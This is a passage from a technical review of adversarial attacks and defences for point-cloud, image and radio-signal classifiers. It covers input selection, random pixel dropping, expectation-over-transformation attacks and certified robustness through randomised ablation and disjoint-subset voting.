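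PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of only 0.01 per coordinate also defeated DUP-Net, reducing its accuracy to 5.4 per cent. Sun and colleagues call these attacks naive in one place and adaptive in another, so it is unclear whether the attacks included the removal step. They attribute the attacks' success to the upsampler's sensitivity to such perturbations. The distance rule may also be weak against L∞ attacks, which move all the points a little instead of a few points a long way. In the ten-point example, if five points rather than one have an average distance of 2, the threshold rises to 2.05 and the rule keeps all ten.

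Later defences have kept the outlier removal step. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) describes IF-Defense, which removes outliers, then uses a second network to estimate the object's surface and spread the remaining points evenly over it. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) presents an attack that divides a cloud into random parts as it searches for a perturbation, and reports better results than earlier attacks on two datasets. A perturbation found this way might depend less on which points survive, and so be harder to remove by selection.

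### Attacking the selection itself

The gradient used to attack DUP-Net does not account for changes in the selection. Sun and colleagues also attacked GvG-PointNet++, whose selection is differentiable enough to target directly. This defence divides the point cloud into local regions and trains the network to predict the centre of the whole object from each one. If a region's prediction is too far from the true centre, the defence treats the region as disturbed by an attacker and discards its features.

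The original evaluation of this defence used only the classification loss. Sun and colleagues added the loss for the predicted centres, and also tried that second loss alone:

| What the attack targets | Accuracy, L∞ limit 0.01 | Accuracy, L∞ limit 0.05 | Accuracy, L2 limit 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 30.6% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| Classification and selection | 20.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| Selection only | 17.9% | 0.0% | 8.5% |

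Under the L∞ limits, the most damaging attack targeted only the predicted centres, making the defence discard so many good regions that the classifier had too few to work with. Under the L2 limit, attacking both the centres and the classification was slightly more damaging, probably because this energy limit favours large changes to a few points, while spoiling the selection requires disturbing many regions.

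After these attacks, Sun and colleagues turned to adversarial training. PointNet reached 47.0 per cent accuracy under attack when it combined the points' features in a trainable way, and 18.5 per cent when it took the largest value of each feature. Taking the largest value is also a form of selection, and an attacker can influence it by moving one point so that it supplies a feature in place of another.

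### What applies to radio

An attacker does not need to approximate gradients through a radio index set learned in advance, because keeping 64 of 128 positions is a linear operation, like downsampling speech but without interpolation. The informed attacker in both radio experiments knew the exact list, so the results for that attacker already account for the selection. DUP-Net's fall from 84.5 to 0 per cent is therefore no reason to expect a similar fall in those results.

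The radio attacks may still have had the weakness shown in the speaker-recognition tests, because Yi and El Gamal's published formula does not require the wrong answer to outscore the right one by any margin. A radio attacker could probably achieve such a margin, since the 2024 experiment allowed a perturbation with 2.5 per cent of the signal's power at 16 dB, while the highest-confidence speech perturbation used 0.09 per cent.

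Approximation becomes relevant when a receiver selects samples separately for each signal. If the receiver ranks samples by magnitude, an attacker could fix the current selection, compute the gradient for the kept samples and rank them again after each step, as in the attack on DUP-Net. An attacker could also push useful samples down the ranking so that the receiver discards them, as in the attack on GvG-PointNet++. Neither radio experiment with attackers included magnitude ranking. Shapley-based removal lies between fixed and per-signal selection, because its list is fixed for most signals but comes from data that the attacker can influence.

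The radio experiments did not try comparing two answers, as Hussain and colleagues did. A receiver could classify each signal once with all 128 samples and once with 64, and raise an alarm if the answers differ. An attacker would have to make both classifiers give the same wrong answer. This would probably be easier than in speech, where the attacker had to produce an exact phrase, because a radio attacker can settle for any of nine wrong modulation types. False alarms would also be a problem. At 16 dB, the two classifiers in the 2024 experiment were 98.4 and 94.2 per cent accurate without an attack, so they must have disagreed on between 4.2 and 7.4 per cent of ordinary signals.

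## Random pixel dropping and the attacker who averages over the draws

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, drew a new random selection of pixels for every image and reported better robustness under all three norms. An attacker who knows the sampling probabilities can still search for a perturbation that works against most draws.

### Classifying an image from a tenth of its pixels

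The method multiplies an image by a random mask of zeros and ones, in which each entry is zero with probability r, the drop rate. Image values run from −1 to 1, so a dropped value becomes mid-grey. In the formula, each colour of a pixel has its own random entry, so a pixel can lose its red value and keep its green one. During training, every image gets a new mask each time the network processes it.

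Hosseini and colleagues expect this to work because neighbouring pixels have nearly the same content. Once the classifier has one of them, the others add little, and a scattered selection can keep most of the information. They tested the idea on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10. For the photographs, accuracy without an attack was:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 93.9% |
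| 90% dropped | 90% dropped | 81.1% |
| Drop rate random, from 0 to 100% | 90% dropped | 83.0% |

On the traffic signs, dropping 90 per cent of the values cost only about 4 points.

Hosseini and colleagues used a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, it could change up to 3 per cent of the pixels, change every value by up to 16/255 (the L∞ limit), or make changes with an L2 norm of up to 1. The L2 and L∞ limits were twice as large for traffic signs. To account for the randomness, they drew 10 masks at each step, computed the gradient for each masked image and followed the average. They tried two loss functions, with and without a target class, and kept the most damaging results.

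Accuracy under attack rose with the drop rate on both datasets and under every norm, while accuracy without an attack fell. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the numbers in the text. Under the L0 limit, the defence also averaged the classifier's output over 10 masks and rejected an image if the probabilities were spread too evenly over the classes. With both additions, accuracy at high drop rates was about the same with or without an attack.

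That result depends partly on the rejection rule, since a rejected attack presumably counts as a success for the defence. None of the attacks was designed to pass the rule by keeping the probabilities concentrated, although the targeted ones push towards a confident wrong answer anyway.

Dropping pixels works by taking away the attacker's control over which altered pixels reach the classifier together, not by removing them all. An attacker with an L0 limit of 3 per cent can alter about 31 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. At a drop rate of 90 per cent, about three of these survive an average draw, and at least one survives in at least 96 per cent of draws. The altered share of the remaining pixels is still 3 per cent on average.

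Ten masks are also few at this drop rate. Any given value is missing from all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, leaving the attacker no gradient for it at that step. With 40 masks, the probability would be 1.5 per cent. New masks at later steps would fill many of the gaps, but Hosseini and colleagues don't give the number of steps. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that evaluations of random defences typically use 10 to 30 draws, and argues that they need enough draws to approximate the classifier's average output accurately. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, describe Hosseini and colleagues' method as a practical defence with no guarantee.

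### Expectation over transformation

Averaging gradients over random draws is a standard attack called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it for physical objects, which a camera may photograph from any angle. They choose the altered input x′ to

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))], with E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε.

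Here t is a random transformation such as a rotation, E is the average over all its possible draws, y is the class the attacker wants, and d is a distance. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

so the attacker can draw a few transformations at each step, average their gradients and move x′ accordingly. The formula limits the change that reaches the classifier, after the transformation. For a jammer, the limit should apply to the transmitted perturbation, before the receiver discards anything.

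Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. The classifier chose the attacker's class in 96.4 per cent of these tests. They also printed a plastic turtle with an altered surface, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. More varied transformations generally required larger perturbations.

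Suppose a receiver picks one of three lists of positions at random: {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {1, 4}. Its classifier adds the two samples at those positions and errs if the attacker lowers their total by more than 1. The attacker's perturbation can have an L2 norm of at most 1. An attack aimed at the first list lowers samples 1 and 2 by 0.71 each. Sample 1 is in all three lists and the others are in one each, so the gradient averaged over the lists has the proportions 3 : 1 : 1 : 1. An attack that follows this gradient lowers sample 1 by 0.87 and the others by 0.29 each.

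| Attack | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {1, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at {1, 2} | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Averaged over the lists | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The guess fools the receiver a third of the time, and the averaged attack fools it every time.

Lists with no positions in common are harder to attack. If the receiver chose between {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the averaged attack would lower each total by exactly 1, just too little to succeed, while an attacker who guessed the list would still succeed half the time. This advantage comes from the energy limit. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change all four samples by the full amount, so attacking both lists loses nothing.

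Fresh draws protect better than a fixed list that the attacker knows. In the linear example with 128 equal samples, the ratio of shift to margin was 0.125ρ/μ for an attacker who knew the 64 positions. If the receiver draws 64 new positions each time, all positions have the same average gradient, so the averaged attack spreads its energy evenly. The ratio then falls to 0.088ρ/μ, the same as for a classifier that receives all 128 samples. In this example, random selection cancels the penalty for subsampling but adds no further protection. To explain why their method works, Hosseini and colleagues argue only that an attacker who does not know the mask does less damage than one who does.

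How well an averaged attack works depends on whether a perturbation transfers between draws. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that switching off random units in a network made attacks on CIFAR-10 nearly five times harder. Attacking such a network was about as hard as making perturbations that transfer between networks, which is difficult but possible.

### Random defences that failed

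*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied EOT to several published defences. One of them dropped random pixels and filled the gaps with a smooth reconstruction. It belonged to a group of image transformations, the strongest of which had kept over 60 per cent accuracy under attack. Its designers believed it was crucial that the attacker did not know the random draws. Averaging over the draws, with BPDA for the reconstruction, reduced accuracy to 0 per cent.

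Another defence resized each image at random and padded it to a fixed size. Its designers tested it by attacking a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy only to 32.8 per cent, and they dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Their perturbations had overfitted to the small set, and an attack that used new draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0 per cent. An attack with 10 draws per step did the same to a defence that dropped random activations inside the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes from its own tests that randomness rarely helps a defence that does not use it in a principled way.

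Many of these defences turned out to be weaker still. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) repeated the attacks with only one draw per step and smaller or equal steps. The table gives the success rate, with the number of gradients computed in brackets:

| Defence | Averaged gradients | One draw per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random image transformations | 100% (30,000) | 99.0% (1,000) |
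| Random resizing and padding | 100% (30,000) | 100% (200) |
| Random dropping of activations | 100% (5,000) | 100% (500) |

Each step of the attack uses a new draw, so a long run of small steps already averages over the draws. Explicit averaging helped only when the defence was more random. Against heavy noise, 100 steps with 10 draws each reached the target class in 40.3 per cent of cases, compared with 34.8 per cent for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Dropping 90 per cent of an image is probably one of the more random defences, because each draw hides most of the gradient.

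### Training away the randomness

A very random defence has another problem, because it also confuses the classifier when nobody attacks. Designers usually respond by training the classifier on randomly transformed inputs until it tolerates them. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection. They call a classifier F invariant if

F(t(x)) = F(x)

for every input x and every draw of the transformation t. Transforming the input of such a classifier has no effect on its answers, so it cannot stop an attack either.

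They work through a case with one number as the input. It averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. Retraining then moves the boundary by 1 to compensate. Finally, the defence takes a majority vote over many draws, which cancels the rest of the randomness. The percentages below follow from their formulas if the attacker can move the input by 0.5 and the random number has a standard deviation of 1:

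| Classifier | No attack | Under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the defence is added and falls again as the classifier recovers. The defended classifier's accuracy under attack never exceeds that of the undefended classifier. As in the 2024 radio experiment, the defended classifier loses less accuracy because it was less accurate before the attack. Gao and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to errors that the defence introduces.

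Experiments on ten classes of photographs show a similar pattern. For a defence that applied up to six random transformations to each image, fine-tuning on transformed images raised accuracy on unattacked images to above 90 per cent, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100 per cent. When the defence used strong random noise instead, targeted attacks almost always failed before fine-tuning and became much more effective after it.

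Hosseini and colleagues, writing three years before Gao and colleagues, take the opposite view of training. They present teaching the network to cope with the randomness as an advantage over earlier random defences, which had not done so. Their paper also contains some evidence of the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe. When they used one network at several drop rates, higher rates made it more robust but less accurate.

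The invariance argument compares a retrained network with itself, with and without dropping pixels at test time, so it shows only that dropping adds no robustness once the network is invariant. Training with missing pixels may still make a network more robust than ordinary training does. Attacking the retrained network and an ordinary one on complete images would test this.

A classifier might also tolerate the randomness on clean inputs but remain sensitive to it on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues name this as a goal for future defences. Hosseini and colleagues found a hint of it when they removed pixels, because attacked images then gave more evenly spread probabilities than clean images did. An attack designed to prevent that spread would be a fair test.

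In a shorter account of their work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues advise researchers to use randomness differently, by dividing a task into independent parts, each sufficient for a correct answer, so that a perturbation against one part does not transfer to another. One of their examples is recognising a spoken keyword from separate frequency bands. They also accept that randomness hinders an attacker who can query the system only a few times.

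### Five radio subsamplers at once

Averaging matters for the proposal by Jameel and colleagues to switch secretly among five subsamplers. The guessing attacker knows everything except which subsampler is in use, which is the situation EOT was designed for. In both radio experiments, however, this attacker guesses one subsampler and computes the perturbation as if the guess were certain to be right. Yi and El Gamal average the accuracies afterwards, which measures accuracy against a typical guess rather than against an attack that averages over the possible subsamplers.

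A joint attack would train a surrogate for each subsampler and then

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [f₁(x + δ) + … + f₅(x + δ)] / 5,

where f₁ to f₅ measure how far each surrogate is from a wrong answer. Five gradients per step give the exact average. The overfitting that weakened the attack on random resizing could not occur here, because the five subsamplers are all there are. On the surrogates, the best joint perturbation has an average loss at least as high as the best guess with the same energy, since the guess is one of the perturbations that the search could choose. Higher loss usually means lower accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee it.

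The linear example gives an idea of the possible gain. Suppose the five lists are unrelated and the attacker has a fixed total energy. The average ratios of shift to margin, in units of ρ/μ, are:

| Attacker | 64 samples kept | 16 samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses one list | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Attacks all five | 0.097 | 0.137 |
| Knows the list | 0.125 | 0.250 |

With 16 samples, attacking all five lists is almost twice as effective as guessing. The real lists probably overlap more than unrelated lists would, which would make attacking them all more effective still.

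Gao and colleagues' point about training applies only loosely, since each subsampler has its own classifier and no single network has to handle the switching. The protection depends instead on how independent the five classifiers are. All five use the same network design, and a perturbation aimed at one was partly effective against the others, so they are not fully independent.

The published results suggest a range for the outcome of a joint attack. With 64 samples in the 2021 experiment, the estimate for a receiver that switches at random would fall from 44.0 to 32.8 per cent if the attacker always knew the choice. That is below the 34.9 per cent for constant uniform selection, so a strong enough joint attack would make switching counterproductive. In the 2024 experiment, the loss for a switching receiver would rise from 4.5 to 10.2 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 8.55 per cent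 for always using the ResNet ranking. The result of a joint attack could fall outside these ranges, particularly if perturbations computed on five surrogates transfer better than those computed on one.

The missing experiment would run as follows:

1. Train five victim classifiers and five separate surrogates at each subsampling rate.
2. For each test signal, compute one perturbation from the average loss of the five surrogates, with a fixed limit on its total energy over all 128 samples.
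3. Choose the receiver's subsampler at random after fixing the perturbation, and measure accuracy over many choices.
4. Repeat with a single guess, with the true choice known and with plain noise, all at the same energy.
5. Attack a classifier that receives all 128 samples with the same energy.

The outcome of this experiment is unknown.

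## Randomised ablation: selection with a guarantee

Most of the accuracy figures for selection come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Levine and Feizi developed a version of random selection, called randomised ablation, that comes with a proof. For a given input, they calculate a number of values that an attacker can change, by any method, without altering the answer. Randomised ablation resembles uncertified pixel dropping, but it classifies many random selections of the same input and takes a vote.

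### The votes an attacker can reach

Suppose an input has d values. The defender picks k positions at random, marks the others as missing and classifies the result with a base classifier trained on such inputs. The defender repeats this many times and returns the most common class. Let p be the share of all possible subsets of k positions for which the base classifier outputs that class.

An attacker now changes r of the values. A subset that contains none of the changed positions gives the base classifier exactly the same input as before, so its vote stays the same. The remaining subsets may vote in any way. There are C(d, k) subsets in total, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid the changed positions. The vote share of any class therefore changes by at most

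Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

The winning class keeps its majority if p − Δ is greater than 1/2, where p is its share of the votes and Δ is the share of subsets that contain a changed value. For example, five values have ten subsets of two, and each value appears in four of them, so changing one value gives Δ = 0.4. A class with all ten votes keeps at least six, but a class with eight might keep only four, so its majority is not guaranteed.

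Knowing the scheme or the classifier's weights doesn't help an attacker break the guarantee, because the calculation already assumes that every subset containing a changed value votes as the attacker wishes. Choosing which positions to change doesn't help either, since each is equally likely to appear in a draw. Averaging gradients over the draws may find the most damaging perturbation, but it is still subject to the limit. However, the attacker must not be able to predict the actual draws, because a finite set of draws contains some positions more often than others, and the attacker could target those.

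The guarantee also applies when the received signal has already been attacked. The receiver can calculate how many changes to that signal are guaranteed to leave its answer the same. If the attacker made no more changes than that, the clean signal would have produced the same answer, although that answer may still be wrong.

### Estimating the vote share

There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose 16 samples from 128, too many to count every vote, so the defender has to estimate p from a limited number of draws. The estimate may be too high by chance. If 100 draws all vote for one class, the true share could still be as low as 97 per cent, since all 100 would then agree about one time in twenty. The proof requires a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with a stated probability.

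Levine and Feizi use 1,000 draws to identify the leading class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower bound on its share, with 95 per cent confidence. If all 10,000 agree, the bound is 99.97 per cent. When classifying an input, the method abstains if the leading classes are too close to separate.

### A signal of 128 samples

For a radio example of 128 samples, the formula gives these limits:

| Samples kept in each draw | Vote share lost to one changed sample | Most changed samples that a vote can tolerate | Vote share needed for that |
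|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 32 | 0.25 | 2 | 93.9% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 10 | 98.8% |

With 64 samples kept, any given sample appears in half of all subsets. Changing one sample could therefore reduce a unanimous vote to exactly half, which is not a majority. This method therefore can't guarantee anything at the subsampling rate that worked best in both radio experiments.

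With 16 samples kept, the loss is 0.125 for one changed sample, 0.235 for two, 0.332 for three, 0.418 for four and 0.493 for five. For six it is 0.559, which is too large to certify even with a unanimous vote. The vote must also be estimated, and a hundred unanimous draws, with their bound of 97 per cent, certify four changed samples but not five.

Smaller subsets reduce accuracy. In the 2021 experiment, keeping 16 samples instead of 64 lowered the accuracy of uniform selection by 14 points without an attack, though a vote over many subsets might recover some of that. Randomised ablation also removes the original reasons for subsampling, because the receiver must measure all 128 samples and classify each signal thousands of times.

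### Results on images

A classifier's certified accuracy at r changes is the share of test examples that it classifies correctly with a guarantee that r changes to the input won't alter the prediction. The last column below gives the median certificate, which is the largest r at which certified accuracy was at least 50 per cent.

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, ablation | Median certificate |
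|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Keeping more pixels made the CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate but less robust. With 150 pixels, accuracy was 85.2 per cent and the median certificate fell to 4. On MNIST, 5 pixels were too few to recognise most digits, and with 100 the certificate was half as large as with 45.

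These certificates are lower limits on robustness. When Levine and Feizi attacked the MNIST classifier with a method that needs no gradients, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The classifier's true median therefore lies between the certified 8 and 31, and a stronger attack could reduce only the upper figure.

The base classifier does better when it can tell which values are missing. An earlier scheme replaced the discarded pixels with random values instead of marking them, and its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 colour value on ImageNet. Using a special marker mattered less, since filling the gaps with the average grey lowered the MNIST certificate only from 8 pixels to 7. This is probably because exact average grey is rare enough in real images that the classifier can still recognise the gaps.

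Subsampling did not prevent the CIFAR-10 base classifier from overfitting. With 75 random pixels per image, it was 99.3 per cent accurate on its training images and 74.1 per cent on new ones. It had memorised the training images although it never received a complete one and hardly ever received the same subset of pixels twice.

### Tighter counting

The condition p − Δ > 1/2 is stricter than necessary when the opposing votes are divided among several classes. Suppose the winner has 60 per cent of the votes and the runner-up 10. In the worst case, every affected vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner stays ahead as long as its 50-point lead exceeds 2Δ. If 16 of 128 samples are kept, this certifies two changes, while the majority condition certifies none.

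In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the lead and prove that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the base classifier. They also certify that a class stays among the k most popular. The correct class was certified to remain in the top three for 69.2 per cent of ImageNet images when an attacker could change any 5 pixels.

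*AdaptDel* (2025) addresses text, where inputs vary greatly in length, and adjusts the share of the input that it deletes. It reports mean certificates more than 50 per cent larger than those of two earlier methods. A modulation classifier whose examples all have 128 samples would probably gain less from this adjustment.

### Voting over disjoint subsets

With random subsets, one changed value can affect many votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, instead divide the input positions into fixed subsets that do not overlap and train a separate classifier on each. One changed value then affects only one vote. If ties go to the winner, the answer survives

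(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

changes, rounded down. The defender can count these votes exactly, so the guarantee needs no confidence bound. It even holds if the attacker also tampered with the same positions throughout the training data.

A radio receiver could divide 128 samples among eight classifiers, giving each 16. A unanimous vote would certify the prediction against changes to any four samples. Randomised ablation with 16 samples per vote can certify it against five, but only with 99.3 per cent of the vote. With seven-eighths of the vote, both methods certify it against three.

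Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with the improved ablation of Jia and colleagues on images and on two tables of data, one for predicting temperatures and one for house prices:

| Data | Inputs | Median certificate, ablation | Median certificate, disjoint subsets | Accuracy, ablation | Accuracy, disjoint subsets, at ablation's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 | 13 | 64.7% | 75.0% |
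| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 12 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 4 | 75.2% | 85.3% |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 3 | 67.2% | 84.6% |

The larger certificates on images depend on a run-off, in which every classifier chooses between the two leading classes. On tabular data, disjoint subsets had the advantage of working with decision trees, while ablation had to use linear models, but disjoint subsets still did better when both used linear models. The Weather dataset has as many inputs as a radio example, but they are different kinds of measurement rather than successive points of one wave.

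Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds with disjoint subsets and 5.4 seconds with ablation. But training with disjoint subsets was about ten times slower, because it required 115 classifiers.

For images, regularly spaced subsets gave up to 15.6 points more certified accuracy than randomly chosen ones. The radio equivalent would be a set of uniform subsamplers with different starting points. At a rate of 1/8 on RadioML2016.10b, each classifier would receive one sample per symbol, always from the same position within it. Classifiers that received only the transitions between symbols might vote for the wrong class more often, with each wrong vote cancelling a correct one.

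### Certificates for point clouds

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies random subsets of the points in a three-dimensional scan, where an attacker can add or delete points as well as move them. The base classifier receives 16 of an object's 2,048 points in each draw. If an attacker moves 30 points, 21 per cent of the subsets are affected, so the guarantee requires the winning class to lead the vote by more than 42 percentage points. If the attacker deletes 30 points instead, the required lead is half as large, because deletion removes votes for the winner without turning them into votes for a rival.

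On ModelNet40, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7 per cent against 30 modified points, while an attack of that size reduced ordinary PointNet to 0 per cent. PointGuard certified 64.3 per cent against any deletion of 100 points, whereas DUP-Net had scored 67.7 per cent under one deletion attack. *EPiC* (2023) judges PointGuard clearly inferior in overall accuracy, reporting that its own version of the base classifier was 80.5 per cent accurate on 16-point subsets.

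*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the successor of PointGuard, uses disjoint subsets. A point cloud has no order, so points cannot be assigned to groups by their position in a list. *PointCert* instead feeds each point's coordinates into a hash function, a fixed calculation with random-looking results, which assigns the point to one of 400 groups. Moving a point can therefore move it to another group, which affects two votes. Radio samples do have an order, so they could be assigned by position, and a changed sample would affect only one vote.

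PointCert certified 79 per cent of objects against 50 perturbed points out of 10,000, and PointGuard certified none. However, PointGuard used 256 points per subset in this comparison, so that the two methods would be about equally accurate without an attack. At that setting, 73 per cent of subsets contain at least one of 50 modified points, so PointGuard could not have certified any object, whatever the classifier predicted. With 16 points per subset, only 8 per cent would contain one.

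### Small changes to every sample

All these guarantees depend on how many values an attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes. This suits an attack such as a sticker on an object, but a jammer that transmits continuously at low power changes all 128 samples. Every subset then contains perturbed samples, so Δ is 1 and there is no guarantee, however weak the transmission is. The K/N result for sparse front ends does cover small changes to every value, but it does not certify a neural network's answer.

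Ablation is poorly suited even to a short burst. At the dataset's sampling rate, a burst within the signal's own frequency band lasts roughly six samples or more, and ablation that keeps 16 samples can certify only five changes. A receiver could make use of the changed samples being adjacent, as some defences against stickers do. If each vote used 16 consecutive samples, with the end of the signal joined to its beginning, a six-sample burst would touch 21 of the 128 possible stretches, or 16 per cent, but each vote would be based on only two symbols.

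The more natural guarantee against a jammer covers every perturbation up to a given energy. Randomised smoothing provides one by classifying many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added throughout, and taking a vote. Its standard certificate is an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p is the winning class's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the 2024 experiment, the perturbation at 16 dB had 2.5 per cent of the signal's power. Even if an answer won 99 per cent of the vote, certifying it against that perturbation would require noise about 1.2 times as strong as the signal. Few modulation classifiers would still give nearly unanimous answers in such noise.

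Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) point out that neither PointGuard nor PointCert can certify small shifts of every point. In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, they claim to close this gap by changing how points are selected. Their method, FreqCert, finds the spatial frequency at which each point responds most strongly, draws 32 overlapping groups of points with similar frequencies, and takes a vote. On ModelNet40, they report certificates for total shifts of up to about 0.12, or less than 0.004 per point when spread over 1,024 points.

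The argument in the paper's main text limits how many points can move to a different frequency and so change groups. But a point that stays in its group still has slightly different coordinates, which may be enough to change the classifier's vote. The 2021 radio experiment shows how much this matters, because the informed attacker did severe damage even though the receiver's list of positions was fixed.
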